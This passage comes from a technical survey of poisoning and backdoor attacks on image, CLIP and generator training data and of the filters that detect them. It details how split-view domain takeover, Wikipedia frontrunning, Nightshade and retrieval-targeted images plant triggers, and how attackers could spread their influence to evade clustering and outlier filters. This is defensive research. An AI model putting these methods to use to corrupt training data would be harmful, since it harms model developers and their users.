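Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the dataset, and partly to the network's design and training. Deleting images may not remove these backdoors, because a trigger patch need not correspond to any group of training images, and where the trigger is a tennis ball, the images responsible are correct examples of a class the owner wants. Tao and colleagues retrain the model to resist the triggers they find, which removed the backdoors they studied and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Filtering out every planted image therefore stops an attacker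 from choosing the trigger, but the network can still have natural ones.

### The strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for a filter to single out the attacker's.

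To measure strength, they look at how much one more example of a feature changes the network's predictions. A feature φ here is any property that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Its support, Φ, is the set of training images that have it. The calculation starts by training many networks on random subsets of the data. For an image z in Φ, it considers only networks whose subset left out z but contained exactly k other images with the feature. It then averages their margin on z, which is the score for z's given label minus the highest score for any other label. The average over all z in Φ is g(k), and the strength is

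s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one picture of a rare dog breed may greatly improve predictions for other pictures of that breed, so the breed's features are strong. Adding one more picture with grass in it changes little. For a trigger to work, g must be low when the training data contain no poisoned images and high when they contain all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between.

The assumption also requires the trigger to be stronger than any other feature with the same number of images at a particular k, the number of poisoned images in each random subset. If there are 1,000 poisoned images and each subset holds half the data, k is about 500. Suppose the margin rises from −3 to 5 over the first 200 poisoned images and then stays level. The trigger's strength averages 0.04 over those 200 images but is zero at 500, so the measurement would miss a highly successful trigger.

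Nobody knows in advance which images contain the trigger, so the filter has to find the group with the greatest strength. Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, an earlier technique that approximates a network's margin on an image by adding up one weight for every training image in the subset. The weight of image x for image z estimates how much including x in training raises the margin on z. The strength of a feature is then roughly

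average over z in Φ of (mean weight of images in Φ − mean weight of all other images)

The network learns the same trigger from the poisoned images, so they raise one another's margins and have high weights for one another. Like k-means, the filter searches for a group of related images, but it relates them by their influence on predictions rather than by how close their embeddings are.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned images are the unique best group if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough amount and the weights are accurate enough. The proof assumes that the filter knows the number of poisoned images and can find the best group exactly. Neither is realistic, so the practical version works as follows:

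1. Choose a group size between 10 and 5,120 and pick that many images at random.
2. Swap images in and out of the group for as long as a swap increases its strength.
3. Repeat this from 1,000 random starts for each of ten group sizes.
4. Give every image a score for how often it ended up in a final group, counting small groups more heavily.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, usually 10% of the dataset, and train a new network.

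They tested this on CIFAR-10 in eight settings. The next table gives the attack success rate after each defence, in per cent. A dash means they report no result. ISPL (inverse self-paced learning) relies on the assumption that poisoned images do not help the network classify clean ones. In settings 5 and 6, the attacker also distorted the images to make the trigger easier to learn.

| Setting | No filter | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
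|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong labels, 1.5% | 87.9 | 88.3 | 87.7 | 73.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2. Wrong labels, 5% | 96.4 | 96.3 | – | 95.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3. Wrong labels, 1.5% | 50.5 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4. Wrong labels, 5% | 99.2 | 99.0 | – | 95.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 5. Clean-label, 1.5% | 15.7 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 6. Clean-label, 5% | 58.6 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
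| 7. Clean-label, 5% | 26.1 | 23.6 | 18.5 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| 8. Clean-label, 10% | 50.6 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 24.7 | 26.1 | 3.4 |

Khaddaj and colleagues define the poisoned share as a fraction of the whole training set. For the clean-label settings, however, it is probably a fraction of the target class. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is an entire class, and removing most of a class would have lowered the network's accuracy far more than the filtering did.

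The strongest-feature filter was the only one to bring the attack success rate below 4% in every setting. But ISPL was at least as good in the first six, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point throughout, while the strongest-feature filter lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The larger loss is unsurprising, because the filter removed a tenth of the images, and a fifth in setting 2, including thousands of clean ones. SPECTRE had almost no effect on the wrong-label attacks, whereas Qi and colleagues found that it removed nearly all the poison in ordinary attacks. The two teams used different networks, triggers and amounts of poison, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but SPECTRE's success evidently depends on such details.

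The assumption failed in setting 2, where the measured strength barely distinguished poisoned from clean images (AUC 60.9%). Each random half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, as in the example with 1,000 images. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 99.3%, and the table uses this version. They diagnosed the problem by looking at networks' outputs on images they knew to be poisoned. An owner without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes, with no certain way to tell which result to trust.

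The search can also miss poisoned images even when the assumption holds. In settings 3 and 4, strength computed with knowledge of the poisoned images had an AUC of about 98%, but the scores from the search reached only 74% and 80%. Removing the top-scoring images still reduced the attack success rate to 1.2% and 2.3%, so finding some of the poisoned images was enough in these cases.

The eight settings do not include the attacks by Qi and colleagues, which would be an informative test. The poisoned images in those attacks have embeddings close to those of clean images, but the network must still learn from them to respond to the trigger, and datamodels might detect that influence. An attacker who knew about this filter could try to spread the influence across more images.

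On scraped data, the strongest feature may have nothing to do with an attack. Suppose one shop supplies hundreds of the "vase" images and prints its logo on each. The network could learn the logo as a sign of a vase, and the filter might remove all the shop's photographs. This would remove a real weakness, since anyone could otherwise add the logo to another picture to make the network classify it as a vase, but it would also delete hundreds of correctly labelled images.

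Most such uses would also require too much computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each setting, which took only about a day on 16 graphics processors because each network needed 40 seconds. The weights for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images fill a table with 2.5 billion entries. A table for WebVision's 2.4 million images would have about 6 trillion, and each of the 100,000 networks would have to learn 1,000 classes from over a million photographs.

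## Poisoning the images that a search or download returns, 2022–2026

In most of the poisoning experiments described so far, researchers added poisoned images directly to a finished dataset and chose how many to use. An attacker targeting a scraped dataset must first get his images collected. He can choose the captions, search terms and classes under which they will appear, though he can't alter images on other people's sites. A clustering filter then receives classes whose contents he has partly chosen, and in a small class his images may outnumber the genuine ones.

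### Links whose images change

A published list of links fixes a dataset's addresses and captions, but the pictures at those addresses can change. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe an attack they call split-view poisoning, in which the person training a model downloads a different picture from the one the dataset's makers saw. They studied expired domains, which anyone can take over once the owner stops paying the yearly fee. An attacker who takes over a domain can put new pictures at the old addresses but can't edit the captions in the list, so they have to look for domains whose captions suit their purpose.

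Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked them by the number of images per dollar. The table shows seven of the datasets, and the values in its last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 | Downloads per month |
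|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.02% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.15% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.06% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.15% | 33 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3 | 1.04% | 0.11% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.79% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.48% | 15 |

Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, would have cost $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M, which came out during the study, was vulnerable on the day of its release. An attacker could have bought control of 0.15% of its images that day for $10,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links.

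Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains from each and logging the requests for six months. They answered every request with an error message and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They found no sign that anyone had done so. In CC3M, they looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and the only match belonged to a domain trader who served advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images, or 45%, had changed noticeably by August 2022, but none of the few thousand domains they sampled looked malicious. Criminals do use expired domains to attack websites. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites a case where someone took over the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014 and used it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 online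 shops.

The exposure figures are four years old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count in 2025 or 2026. The share of images on expired domains has probably grown as the datasets have aged. According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), the 50 largest domains supply about 45% of the images in two English subsets of CommonPool, a later dataset of links. Large hosts such as Pinterest are unlikely to let their domains lapse, so most of the exposed images must come from smaller sites.

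Buying an expired domain could give an attacker control of most of the images of a rare subject. For example, a defunct orchid society's website might have hosted most of the pictures of one species. Carlini and colleagues report exposure for whole datasets but do not break it down by subject.

Replacing images also raises the share of poison faster than adding them, because each planted image removes a genuine one. Suppose 1,000 links lead to photographs of an orchid. An attacker who adds 500 images supplies a third of the class, while one who takes over 500 of the links supplies half. Link rot raises the share further, because genuine images disappear while the attacker's sites stay up for as long as he pays for them. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, about 2.9 million were still online in 2023.

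A second attack in the same paper, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's regular snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit a page shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the change even if an editor soon reverses it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if the site had not blocked or slowed the vandal. The attack would mainly target text datasets, though some image datasets also link to pictures from Wikipedia.

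### One image behind a thousand captions

Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M to test whether so little poison could have an effect. CLIP learns to match images with their captions by embedding both in the same space. It can then classify an image by finding the text label whose embedding is nearest to the image's. The attackers in the experiment could change the images but not their captions.

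In the first test, they chose ten labels, such as "apple", that each appeared in the captions of at least 1,000 images on cheap expired domains. For each label, they picked one unrelated picture and substituted it for 1,000 of those images in their local copy of the dataset, so that the trained model would classify the picture under that label. In the second test, they paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, so that a content filter based on CLIP would block the pictures. The domains for each test would have cost at most $1,000.

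The first attack worked for six of ten pictures (60%) and the second for nine of ten (90%), so one more or one fewer success would change either rate by ten percentage points. Each picture replaced 1,000 of about 400 million images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The main text gives this figure correctly, but an appendix mistakenly gives one ten times smaller. All 20 pictures together took up about 0.005% of the dataset.

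The planted copies were probably also a small minority of the images with the same word in their captions. If a word occurs in 0.04% of LAION-400M's captions, about 163,000 images have that word, and 1,000 copies make up 0.6% of them. That was enough because the attack had to change the model's output for only one picture, and the model trained on that picture 1,000 times in every pass through the data. An attacker who wants to change what the model learns about apples in general has to compete with all the real apple images.

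### The share within a concept

Suppose a dataset of 400 million images contains 200 genuine photographs of a rare concept, and an attacker plants 300 pictures of something else under the same name. The planted pictures make up 0.000075% of the dataset but 60% of the class. K-means would probably separate the two groups. By the earlier calculation for round clouds of points, they need to be only about 1.6 standard deviations apart for this to be the better split. A filter that deletes the smaller group would then remove every genuine photograph, and the dataset's owner could not detect the problem from the overall share of poison.

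The owner could restore a clean majority by clustering the concept together with related ones. In a group of 20,000 images, the 300 planted ones would make up 1.5%. At that share, however, they would have to lie about 6.6 standard deviations from the clean images for k-means to separate them. Natural subgroups among the 20,000 images would increase the required distance.

How rare real concepts are depends on the dataset. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million images often used to train image generators. It treated every noun in the captions as a concept and found that more than 92% of the nouns each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. Among ten words common in image-generation prompts, "night" appeared in 0.22% of captions and "alien" in 0.0087%. Also counting captions with closely related words raised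 the figure for "dragon" from 0.049% to 0.104%.

Even "alien" therefore had about 52,000 images, far more than the 200 in the example. Shan and colleagues refer to concepts with thousands of images, which fits the smaller training set in one of their experiments better than it fits these figures. For most nouns the measurement gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show how many nouns have only a few hundred images. The names of single species or villages would often be rarer than common nouns.

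Shan and colleagues then measured how many poisoned images it takes to corrupt a concept. They began with plain mislabelling, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs, and counted the attack as successful when an automatic classifier no longer classified the generator's "dog" as a dog. They trained one generator from scratch on a million images, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each of the 121 concepts they attacked. Adding 500 poisoned images gave a success rate of 77%, and adding 1,000 gave 92%. These were only 0.05% and 0.1% of the dataset, but about 18% and 31% of the images related to the concept.

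Attacks with 750 poisoned images succeeded 85% of the time against three generators already trained on hundreds of millions of images, even though that training included an average of 986,000 clean images per concept. The attacks probably worked because the poison arrived in an update of only 100,000 new images. If a concept was as common in the update as in 600 million earlier images, the update held about 160 clean images of it, and the poisoned images outnumbered them by more than four to one. A clustering filter that examined only the new images would have treated the poisoned ones as the concept's normal content.

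*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons CLIP models through captions instead of images, also found that the poisoned share of the whole dataset is a poor guide to the danger. As the dataset grew, the attack's success rose and then levelled off, even though the poisoned share stayed fixed.

Checking whether a concept has suddenly become more common may not reveal poisoning, because concept frequencies already vary widely between samples. Shan and colleagues drew pairs of random samples of 500,000 images from LAION-5B, the larger collection behind LAION-Aesthetic, and found that more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between samples. Adding 300 poisoned images to their smaller training set changed the frequency by less than 30% for 91% of the concepts they attacked. For a concept with only 200 images, 300 more would stand out if the owner had a reliable earlier count. But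 an attacker who takes over existing links leaves the captions, and therefore the count, unchanged.

### Identical and varied images

The 1,000 copies in the LAION-400M experiment all had the same embedding, so any density-based method would find them as an extremely tight cluster. But a filter that deletes only outliers or the most spread-out cluster would keep them.

Deleting every tight group instead would remove many harmless images, because websites reuse the same product photographs, logos and news pictures. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B. Deduplication, which keeps one copy from each group, would reduce the attacker's 1,000 copies to one without anyone deciding which groups are malicious.

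An attacker can avoid this by planting images that differ from one another. Nightshade, the optimised attack in Shan and colleagues' paper of the same name, starts from real photographs of dogs with ordinary captions. Like the clean-label attacks without a trigger, it alters each photograph slightly so that the network, here an image generator, represents the dog much as it represents a cat. Each poisoned image comes from a different photograph, so none are copies. About 50 poisoned images gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. On average, the attack needed about 2% as many poisoned images as there were clean images related to the concept.

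Nightshade gains its strength by pushing every poisoned image towards typical pictures of the same other concept, whereas clean pictures of dogs differ so much that their effects on the network partly cancel out. The altered pictures of dogs might therefore form a cluster in the embeddings of the generator under attack, or one like it. A filter that uses a different network may not be able to tell them from clean ones. Shan and colleagues didn't test k-means or DBSCAN, but their results for other filters, each allowed to remove 10% of the clean images, suggest that the choice of network matters a great deal.

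| Filter | Kind of poison | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between image and caption | Plain mislabelling | 89% |
| Agreement between image and caption | Nightshade | 47% |
| High training loss | Nightshade | 47% |
| One-class SVM on gradients | Nightshade | Less than 32% |

The first filter uses an alignment model such as CLIP to score how well each caption describes its image. It caught most of the cats labelled as dogs. Nightshade's alterations barely affected the alignment model, probably because it responds to a picture's general content, while the generator's encoder has to preserve fine detail. The gradients in the last row are the changes each image would make to the network's weights during training.

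The filter based on training loss removed about half of the poison, leaving 159 of 300 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate fell by less than five percentage points. Shan and colleagues suggest that an alignment model adapted to resemble the attacked generator might detect more. By the same reasoning, an owner could cluster the generator's own embeddings, although the natural variety among dog pictures might still hide a group that makes up 2% of them.

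Nightshade's makers offer it to artists as a deterrent against scraping without permission, and they report 250,000 downloads in its first five days. A dataset may therefore contain poison from many unconnected people, each protecting different subjects. In one test, Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, and the generator's pictures of unrelated subjects also deteriorated. The test used 25,000 poisoned images and 100,000 clean ones, so in this case the poisoned share of the whole dataset was large too.

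### One image for many wordings of a query

An attacker who buys domains can control links that a dataset already contains. To poison a dataset that someone builds by searching, the attacker must get an image into the results, possibly without knowing the exact query. *Poison once, fool many* (Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with an attack called Collisio, which targets image retrieval and does not alter the training of any model.

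The tested search systems embed the written query and every image in a shared space and return the images nearest to the query. Collisio alters one image so that its embedding moves close to that of a target query. To cover other wordings of the query, it also moves the embedding toward a set of paraphrases, or toward machine-written captions of the images that the system already returns. The attacker must know which embedding model the system uses and be able to add an image to its database.

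Lazzaro and colleagues tested the attack on two collections of photographs. Each photograph had several captions by different people, so the team used one as the attacker's target and the others as the users' queries. The table shows how often the altered image came first in the results when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255. The last column gives the best result among the rewording methods.

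| Search model | Collection | Exact query known | Only one wording known | With rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Flickr30k | 100.0% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| CLIP | MSCOCO | 100.0% | 88.8% | 94.0% |
| BLIP-2 | Flickr30k | 85.2% | 31.0% | 38.6% |
| BLIP-2 | MSCOCO | 67.2% | 19.9% | 25.0% |

With CLIP, an image aimed at one wording of a query already appeared in results for most other wordings, and aiming it at rewordings as well raised the success rate by about five percentage points. Getting an altered image ranked first was much harder with BLIP-2, a more accurate model. But dataset builders download many results for each query, so first place matters less to them. On Flickr30k, the altered image was in BLIP-2's top five results 80.7% of the time, even without rewordings.

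These databases held only 1,000 and 5,000 images. A search engine with billions of pictures would have far more genuine images that could rank near the top, so the rates would probably be lower. Search engines may also rank by more than embeddings. Lazzaro and colleagues found that compressing images as JPEGs and using models trained to resist small alterations both weakened the attack substantially, with some loss of accuracy.

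The result undermines the assumption that images with nearby embeddings are similar, since the altered picture may show anything. If the dataset's builder clusters the search results with the same model that retrieved them, the planted image may well be grouped with the genuine ones. It could also be closer to the query than any real photograph and stand out as an outlier. Lazzaro and colleagues tested retrieval but not clustering, so either outcome is possible. Clustering with a different embedding model would be safer, because the alteration is designed for the model used for retrieval.

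### Integrity hashes

To prevent split-view poisoning without clustering, Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish a cryptographic hash of every image along with its link. The hash is a short code computed from the file's exact contents, so any change to the file produces a different code. The user's download program recomputes the hash and discards any image that doesn't match. An attacker who buys a domain can then remove images from the dataset but cannot replace them.

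Most changed images are harmless, however. Websites resize pictures, compress them again or upload sharper versions, and each of these changes alters the hash. When Carlini and colleagues compared CC3M's original files from 2018 with those online in 2023, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million surviving images still matched. A user who kept only images with matching hashes would lose the other 1.8 million, or 62%. About 34,000 of the dataset's images were on expired domains in 2022, so the check would discard roughly 50 times as many images as an attacker could have replaced by buying all those domains.

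COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Checking downloads against these hashes keeps more of the dataset than requiring exact matches, but it offers little security because an attacker can design an image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

Neither kind of hash helps if the attacker published the image before the dataset's makers first collected it, because they would record the hash of the poisoned file. This applies to artists' Nightshade images and to pictures planted for a search engine to find. An owner still has to examine the images themselves to catch these.

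After Carlini and colleagues contacted the makers of the ten datasets, six gained hashes of their images, including CC3M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The group also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. Three new datasets without hashes appeared after the first version of the paper.

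More recent practice is hard to judge. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) records its return as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. Its makers had removed 2,236 links by matching them against lists of known illegal images and addresses, which cannot detect new poison. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that rebuilds part of a disaster-image dataset by downloading from its links until it has 100,000 intact files. The program's checks catch partial downloads and error pages but would accept a complete image from a domain's new owner. Commercial developers may be more careful, but *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that they have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell which of them still rely on LAION's links or whether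 they verify the images.

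## Unlabelled images and image–text pairs, 2021–2026

The poison filters described so far mostly search one class at a time, but many large scraped datasets have no classes. Some contain only images, and others pair each image with a caption that may name several things in the picture or none. Developers use such data for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to represent images without labels, and to train CLIP, which learns from the captions.

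### Filters without classes

Activation Clustering needs class labels because it splits each class in two and treats the smaller part as suspect. Labels also helped the earlier filters because training on them probably made natural subgroups less distinct, as with Chen and colleagues' merged digits, and because a label that contradicted its picture was evidence of poison.

If the owner of an unlabelled dataset clusters all of it and treats each cluster as a class, the poisoned images may fill a cluster of their own, because a network that has learned a trigger tends to give all images with that trigger similar embeddings. Splitting that cluster in two and deleting the smaller part would then leave most of the poisoned images in place.

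The absence of labels also changes which poisons work. Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, studied semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones. They kept the labels of 4,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and put the poisoned images among the rest. When they added a trigger to images from various classes, it worked on about 10% of test images, no better than chance with ten classes. The training algorithm tries to infer the true class of each unlabelled image, and the trigger does not hide what the image shows.

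The attacker therefore has to put the trigger on images that belong to the target class, such as ships. Existing triggers used this way worked 19% to 69% of the time, depending on the attack and the training algorithm. Feng and Li raised this to between 87% and 97% with a faint pattern computed separately for each image. They chose the patterns so that a poisoned image would change the network's weights much as an ordinary ship image would. The same attack worked 29% to 80% of the time on photographs of house numbers.

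Poison among unlabelled images therefore acts as clean-label poison, which k-means detected in Guo and colleagues' tests only when a larger share of images was poisoned. Feng and Li report that their attack evaded both Activation Clustering and DePuD, a detector for unlabelled poison. DePuD trains a network to tell unlabelled images from labelled ones, then flags the images that the network most confidently classifies as unlabelled. It detected images with a visible square trigger, but its scores for images with the faint patterns overlapped almost completely with those for clean images.

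### How few poisoned pairs are enough

In a dataset of image–text pairs, an attacker can write a caption that contradicts the image, and CLIP has no labelled examples to correct it. Carlini and Terzis first studied such attacks in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021). They pasted a small checkerboard patch onto 300 pictures, gave them captions that mentioned the target class, and added them to the 3 million pairs in CC3M, so only 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned. The patch then made CLIP choose the target class for about 50% of test images. Attacks meant to make CLIP misclassify one particular picture succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned pairs.

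The number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis kept the number at 300 while varying the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, and the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened only when the dataset exceeded a million pairs. In these tests, they measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the patch made the embeddings of two images, because counting wrong answers would have required training thousands of models.

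A 0.01% share of poison is far too small to find by splitting the whole dataset in two. By the earlier calculation for round clouds, k-means would isolate the poison only if it lay about 80 standard deviations from the clean images. The same experiments suggest that poisoned images could instead be found by their similarity to each other. With 0.01% poison, pairs of photographs carrying the patch had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, whatever they showed, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs.

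### PatchSearch

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, use k-means to replace the missing classes. Their filter, PatchSearch, then looks for small patches that can move other images from one cluster to another:

1. Train a self-supervised network on the suspect images, embed them all and run k-means with 1,000 clusters.
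2. Pick two random images from each cluster. In each image, find the square of 60 by 60 pixels that contributes most to its cluster assignment. Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions behind a classifier's decision, can do this with the cluster centres in place of classes.
3. Paste the square onto 1,000 other images from the dataset and count how many move to the cluster that the square came from. This count is the poison score.
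4. Give each cluster the highest score among its images and drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores. Repeat from step 2 until no clusters remain.
5. Take the squares from the 20 highest-scoring images, paste them onto random training images and train a small classifier to tell the altered images from the originals.
6. Remove every image that the classifier flags, and train a new network on the rest.

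The 1,000 test images lie close to their cluster centres, so pasting an ordinary patch onto one seldom moves it to another cluster. A teapot image with a square of fur pasted on it should stay in the teapot cluster, but a trigger should move it because the network responds to the trigger regardless of the rest of the image. Because the test measures a patch's effect, it still works if poisoned images make up most of a cluster. CCA-UD, the filter by Guo and colleagues, applied a similar test to embeddings but needed labels and verified clean images.

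The search scores few images because it soon drops most clusters. The first round scores 2,000 images, and each later round scores three-quarters as many as the one before, so the total is about 8,000. This was 6% of the dataset in the main test. The classifier in step 5 then examines every image, including those the search did not score.

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 images in 100 classes. They pasted a 50-by-50-pixel trigger onto half or all of the images in one class (0.5% or 1% of the dataset). After self-supervised training, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the 100 classes, using the embeddings of a small labelled sample. The next table averages results over ten target classes. BYOL and MoCo-v3 are self-supervised training methods, and accuracy is measured on images that carry the trigger.

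| Training method and poisoned share | Removal rate | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy if never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, 0.5% | 98.0% | 42.0%, 0.7% | 35.3%, 61.5% | 60.6% |
| MoCo-v3, 0.5% | 98.8% | 34.5%, 0.8% | 46.9%, 64.5% | 64.6% |
| MoCo-v3, 1% | 99.0% | 51.2%, 1.5% | 37.7%, 63.7% | 64.7% |

Between 40% and 52% of the images PatchSearch removed were clean, but these were less than 1% of all clean images, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most 0.6 points. PatchSearch removed more images, about 6,000 (5%), from a dataset that contained no poison. This is probably because step 5 takes the 20 best candidates even when none of them is a trigger, so the classifier learns to recognise harmless patches, which are common. The loss of accuracy was again small, but a dataset's owner can't treat a long list of removed images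 as evidence of an attack.

The search also depends on how well the network has learned the backdoor. In one setting, the trigger worked on 14.2% of test images and was too weak for PatchSearch to detect. Tejankar and colleagues solved this by cleaning the data with a more vulnerable network before training the intended one. The defender must also guess the size of the trigger. The researchers suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their mean. This method picked the best size in their tests.

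PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture. The faint patterns in Feng and Li's attack cover the whole image, so PatchSearch would probably miss them. A change to training called i-CutMix pastes pieces of other images into each training image, which discourages the network from relying on one small region. It doesn't require finding the poison. With MoCo-v3 and 0.5% poison, i-CutMix reduced the attack success rate from 34.5% to 4.9% by itself and to 0.4% together with PatchSearch. It also raised accuracy on ordinary images by five points.

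### Cluster Activation Masking

If Grad-CAM highlights the wrong part of an image, PatchSearch tests the wrong square. Qian, Xue and colleagues instead locate the trigger by covering parts of the image in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023). Their filter, PoisonCAM, makes 256 copies of an image, blacks out a square at a random position in each, and embeds the copies.

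If covering a square moves the image to a different cluster, the square scores 1. Otherwise it scores between 0 and 1, depending on how far the covered image is from the cluster centre. The program averages these scores at every pixel and selects the window with the highest total. The remaining steps closely follow PatchSearch.

Qian and colleagues compared the two filters on ImageNet-100 with MoCo-v3. They trained their own poisoned networks and ran PatchSearch's published code on them. The table also includes the figures Tejankar and colleagues reported for nominally the same setting.

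| Poisoned share | Filter | Removal rate | Poison among removed images | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, original report | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 |
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, rerun | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,808 |
| 0.5% | PoisonCAM | 98.7% | 49.3% | 1,571 |
| 1% | PatchSearch, original report | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 |
| 1% | PatchSearch, rerun | 99.0% | 20.9% | 10,741 |
| 1% | PoisonCAM | 99.1% | 64.3% | 2,215 |

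Masking did far better than the rerun of PatchSearch, but only slightly better than PatchSearch's original results. The original and rerun results already differ at the step that searches for patches. In the original report, an average of 96.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned. In the rerun, when the target class was Rottweilers, only 10% of the top 20 squares were triggers, compared with 95% for masking.

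Small differences in training may have been enough to mislead Grad-CAM. If so, masking is the safer choice even though the two methods can perform equally well, because a defender has no list of poisoned images to check the search against. But masking requires embedding every searched image 256 times, or about 2 million embeddings for 8,000 images.

At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the rerun of PatchSearch cut the average attack success rate from 38.8% to 4.8%, and masking cut it to 0.7%. Much of PatchSearch's remaining success rate came from two target classes, laptops (24.5%) and pirate ships (15.1%). Qian and colleagues found that a network used only for detection may not need full training. With laptops as the target, the backdoor was nearly as strong after 60 passes through the data as after 200, although with geese it kept strengthening for longer.

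### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP

ImageNet-100 is a subset of a hand-checked dataset, and 0.5% to 1% of its images were poisoned in these tests, 50 to 100 times the 0.01% that was enough to attack CLIP. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used CC3M itself, or the 2.3 million pairs they could still download. They found that poisoned images have unusually sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP's embeddings, so general-purpose outlier detectors can find them.

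The filter first trains CLIP on the suspect data. It then draws random batches of 2,048 pairs and looks for outliers within each batch, using both images and captions as possible neighbours. For an image q, the k-distance is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k usually set to 16. One of the detectors, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares this distance with the k-distances of the neighbours themselves:

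SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

The sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. A score well above 1 means that the image lies in a much sparser region than its neighbours. A related detector, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that reflects the number of directions in which the data spread around that neighbour, but it was nearly as accurate as SLOF in most tests.

The earlier example of values on a line shows why the batches matter. Suppose a batch contains the clean values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and one bad value, 10. With k = 2, the bad value scores 5.25 and the clean ones at most 2. If the batch also contains a second bad value, 11, the two bad values score only 1.9 and 2.3. With a third at 12, no bad value scores above 1.5, and the clean values 1 and 4 look more suspicious than any of the bad ones.

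Poisoned images resemble one another, so in the full dataset they might form a dense cluster, which an outlier filter would keep. But if only 0.01% of pairs are poisoned, a random batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. A poisoned image in a batch is therefore usually the only one, and its nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away, so the filter can remove it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because SLOF also ranked poisoned images almost perfectly when they made up 1% or 5% of the data. At those rates a batch holds about 20 or 100 poisoned images, enough to supply all 16 neighbours, so poisoned images must also lie further from one another than clean images do. At 10%, SLOF's AUC dropped to 0.630, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Raising the number of neighbours, k, to 256, more than the 205 or so poisoned images in a batch, brought the AUC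 back to 1.000.

### Ten attacks on CC3M

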